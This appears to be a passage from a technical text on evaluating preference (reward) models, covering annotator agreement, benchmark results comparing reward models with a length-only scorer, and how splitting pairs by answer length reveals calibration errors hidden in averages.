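Better tools can raise agreement without removing any pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports relabelling its human-verified pairs in several ways. People working without a language model matched the original labels 81% of the time in one group of tasks and 76% in another. For people who had a language model to help check facts and similar verified examples to consult, the rates were 93% and 84%. If the original annotators used the same tools, some of that agreement comes from the shared method.

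By these standards, 90.5% is high, especially since the two source answers to a prompt should often be close in quality. The instruction to ignore length and format probably removed one source of disagreement. GPT-4o's checks may also have dropped some borderline pairs, and compressing a rejected answer can make it clearly worse.

Annotators can agree often and still share a length bias. If two annotators both pick the longer answer whenever they are unsure, they will agree on every pair that neither is sure about, and both will be wrong on those where the shorter answer is better.

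### Votes and checkable answers

Frick and colleagues use more than one kind of label in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, which has two parts. The first contains 16,038 votes from 6,120 visitors to Chatbot Arena, who compared answers from 20 models in more than 121 languages. The visitors wrote their own prompts and had no instructions to ignore length.

The second part uses 2,555 prompts from five benchmarks in mathematics, programming, science, general knowledge and following precise instructions. Four language models supplied 32 answers per prompt, 81,760 in all, and the benchmarks' own checks, rather than human judges, determine which are correct. A preference model should score correct answers above incorrect ones. The errors are real language-model errors, so the test avoids the side effects of rewriting.

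The 2024 results include a scorer that always prefers the longer answer. The middle column covers the votes on hard prompts, and the last column is the average pairwise accuracy over the five benchmarks.

| Scorer | Human votes | Checkable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% |
| Length-only scorer | 59.8% | 46% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61% |
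| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 56% |

On the human votes, the length-only scorer beats Nemotron, a model with 340 billion parameters. But the length-only scorer does worse than chance on checkable answers, and it gets only 31% on the programming benchmark because the longer program is usually the faulty one. Nemotron therefore has an ability that isn't reflected in its 59.3% on the votes. Its lower score there could mean that it misses something visitors reasonably like, or that it doesn't favour length as they do, and we can't tell which from the votes alone.

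Human preference and correctness can also differ on the same pairs. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people compared answers that an automatic judge had already graded for correctness. They called 39 of 96 comparisons a tie. In the other 57, they preferred the higher-graded answer 41 times (72%, with an interval of 59% to 82%). The judge may have been wrong in some of the 16 mismatches, and in others people may have cared about something besides correctness.

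Each kind of label supports a different claim about a preference model:

| Label | What high accuracy supports | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary user's vote | The model predicts what users choose | Whether users chose for good reasons |
| A judgement made under instructions to ignore length | The model recognises better content, as people see it | What users would choose without the instruction |
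| An automatic check of the answer | The model recognises correct answers | Whether it can judge advice, stories or explanations |

Frick and colleagues compared the first and third kinds by training policies with nine preference models and entering the policies in Chatbot Arena. Accuracy on the human votes predicted the policies' popularity better than accuracy on checkable answers did. When the team adjusted the popularity scores for style, the correlation with accuracy on the human votes weakened slightly, while the correlation with accuracy on checkable answers stayed the same. The human votes therefore probably predict popularity partly because both groups of voters like the same style.

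### Checking probabilities by length

A model's probabilities can match human choices on average even when they contain large errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. A tester who records only the probability of the chosen answer can't check how well the probabilities match human choices, because every recorded answer was preferred. *RewardUQ* therefore counts each pair in both orders, so a 70% chance for one answer is also recorded as a 30% chance for the other. Another way to solve this problem is to compare the model's confidence in the answer it scores higher with its accuracy.

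Papers often report one calibration error for a whole test set. On RewardBench, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an error of 26.7% for a model with 69.6% accuracy and 5.2% for one with 90.9% accuracy. *WildReward* (2026) reports an error below 3% on RM-Bench's normal comparisons, after using half of the data to rescale the score gaps and the other half to test the rescaled gaps. The two answers in a normal comparison have the same style, so a low error there doesn't show how accurate the probabilities are when one answer is much longer.

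Splitting the pairs by length can reveal differences that don't show up in the average. In this invented example, a model has 70% confidence in each of 1,000 pairs, and people preferred the longer answer in 600 of them.

| Pairs | Number | Confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 70% | 70.0% | 0 |
| Chosen answer longer | 600 | 70% | 85.0% | −15.0 points |
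| Chosen answer shorter | 400 | 70% | 47.5% | +22.5 points |
| Model favours the longer answer | 720 | 70% | 70.8% | −0.8 points |
| Model favours the shorter answer | 280 | 70% | 67.9% | +2.1 points |

The model is perfectly calibrated on the pooled data, but it is badly underconfident when people chose the longer answer and badly overconfident when they chose the shorter one. The second and third rows group the data by people's choices, which nobody knows in advance, so even a well-calibrated model will look miscalibrated on both subsets if it uses length as a clue.

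The last two rows group the same pairs by which answer the model favours, which is known in advance. The model favours the longer answer in 720 pairs, and people agreed with it in 510 of them, or about 71%. Its 70% confidence is about right whether it favours the longer or the shorter answer. On this test set, the model's probabilities are reliable even though it relies heavily on length.

The model's confidence scores stop being reliable once length no longer predicts the label. If the model keeps its accuracies of 85% and 47.5% on a set like the quality set, where the chosen answer is longer in exactly half the pairs, its overall accuracy is 66%, only slightly below its 70% confidence. But it is right 62% of the time when it favours the longer answer and 76% when it favours the shorter one, so it is overconfident by 8 points in the first case and underconfident by 6 in the second. These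 errors barely showed on the original test set.

Cai and colleagues' small Qwen model shows a similar pattern on the OpenAssistant pairs. Its accuracy was 89% where people had chosen the longer answer and 24% where they had chosen the shorter one. When the pairs are grouped by the model's choice instead, its accuracy was about 65% when it favoured the longer answer and 58% when it favoured the shorter one. A constant confidence of 64% would therefore have looked reasonable on those pairs, even though it was 40 points too high where people had chosen the shorter answer.

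A test set of 368 pairs is too small for the usual calibration error with ten bins. Splitting the pairs by length and then into ten bins leaves about 18 per bin, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show an average error of around 9 points by chance. Comparing average confidence with accuracy in each length group needs far fewer pairs, but it can miss errors that cancel out within a group.
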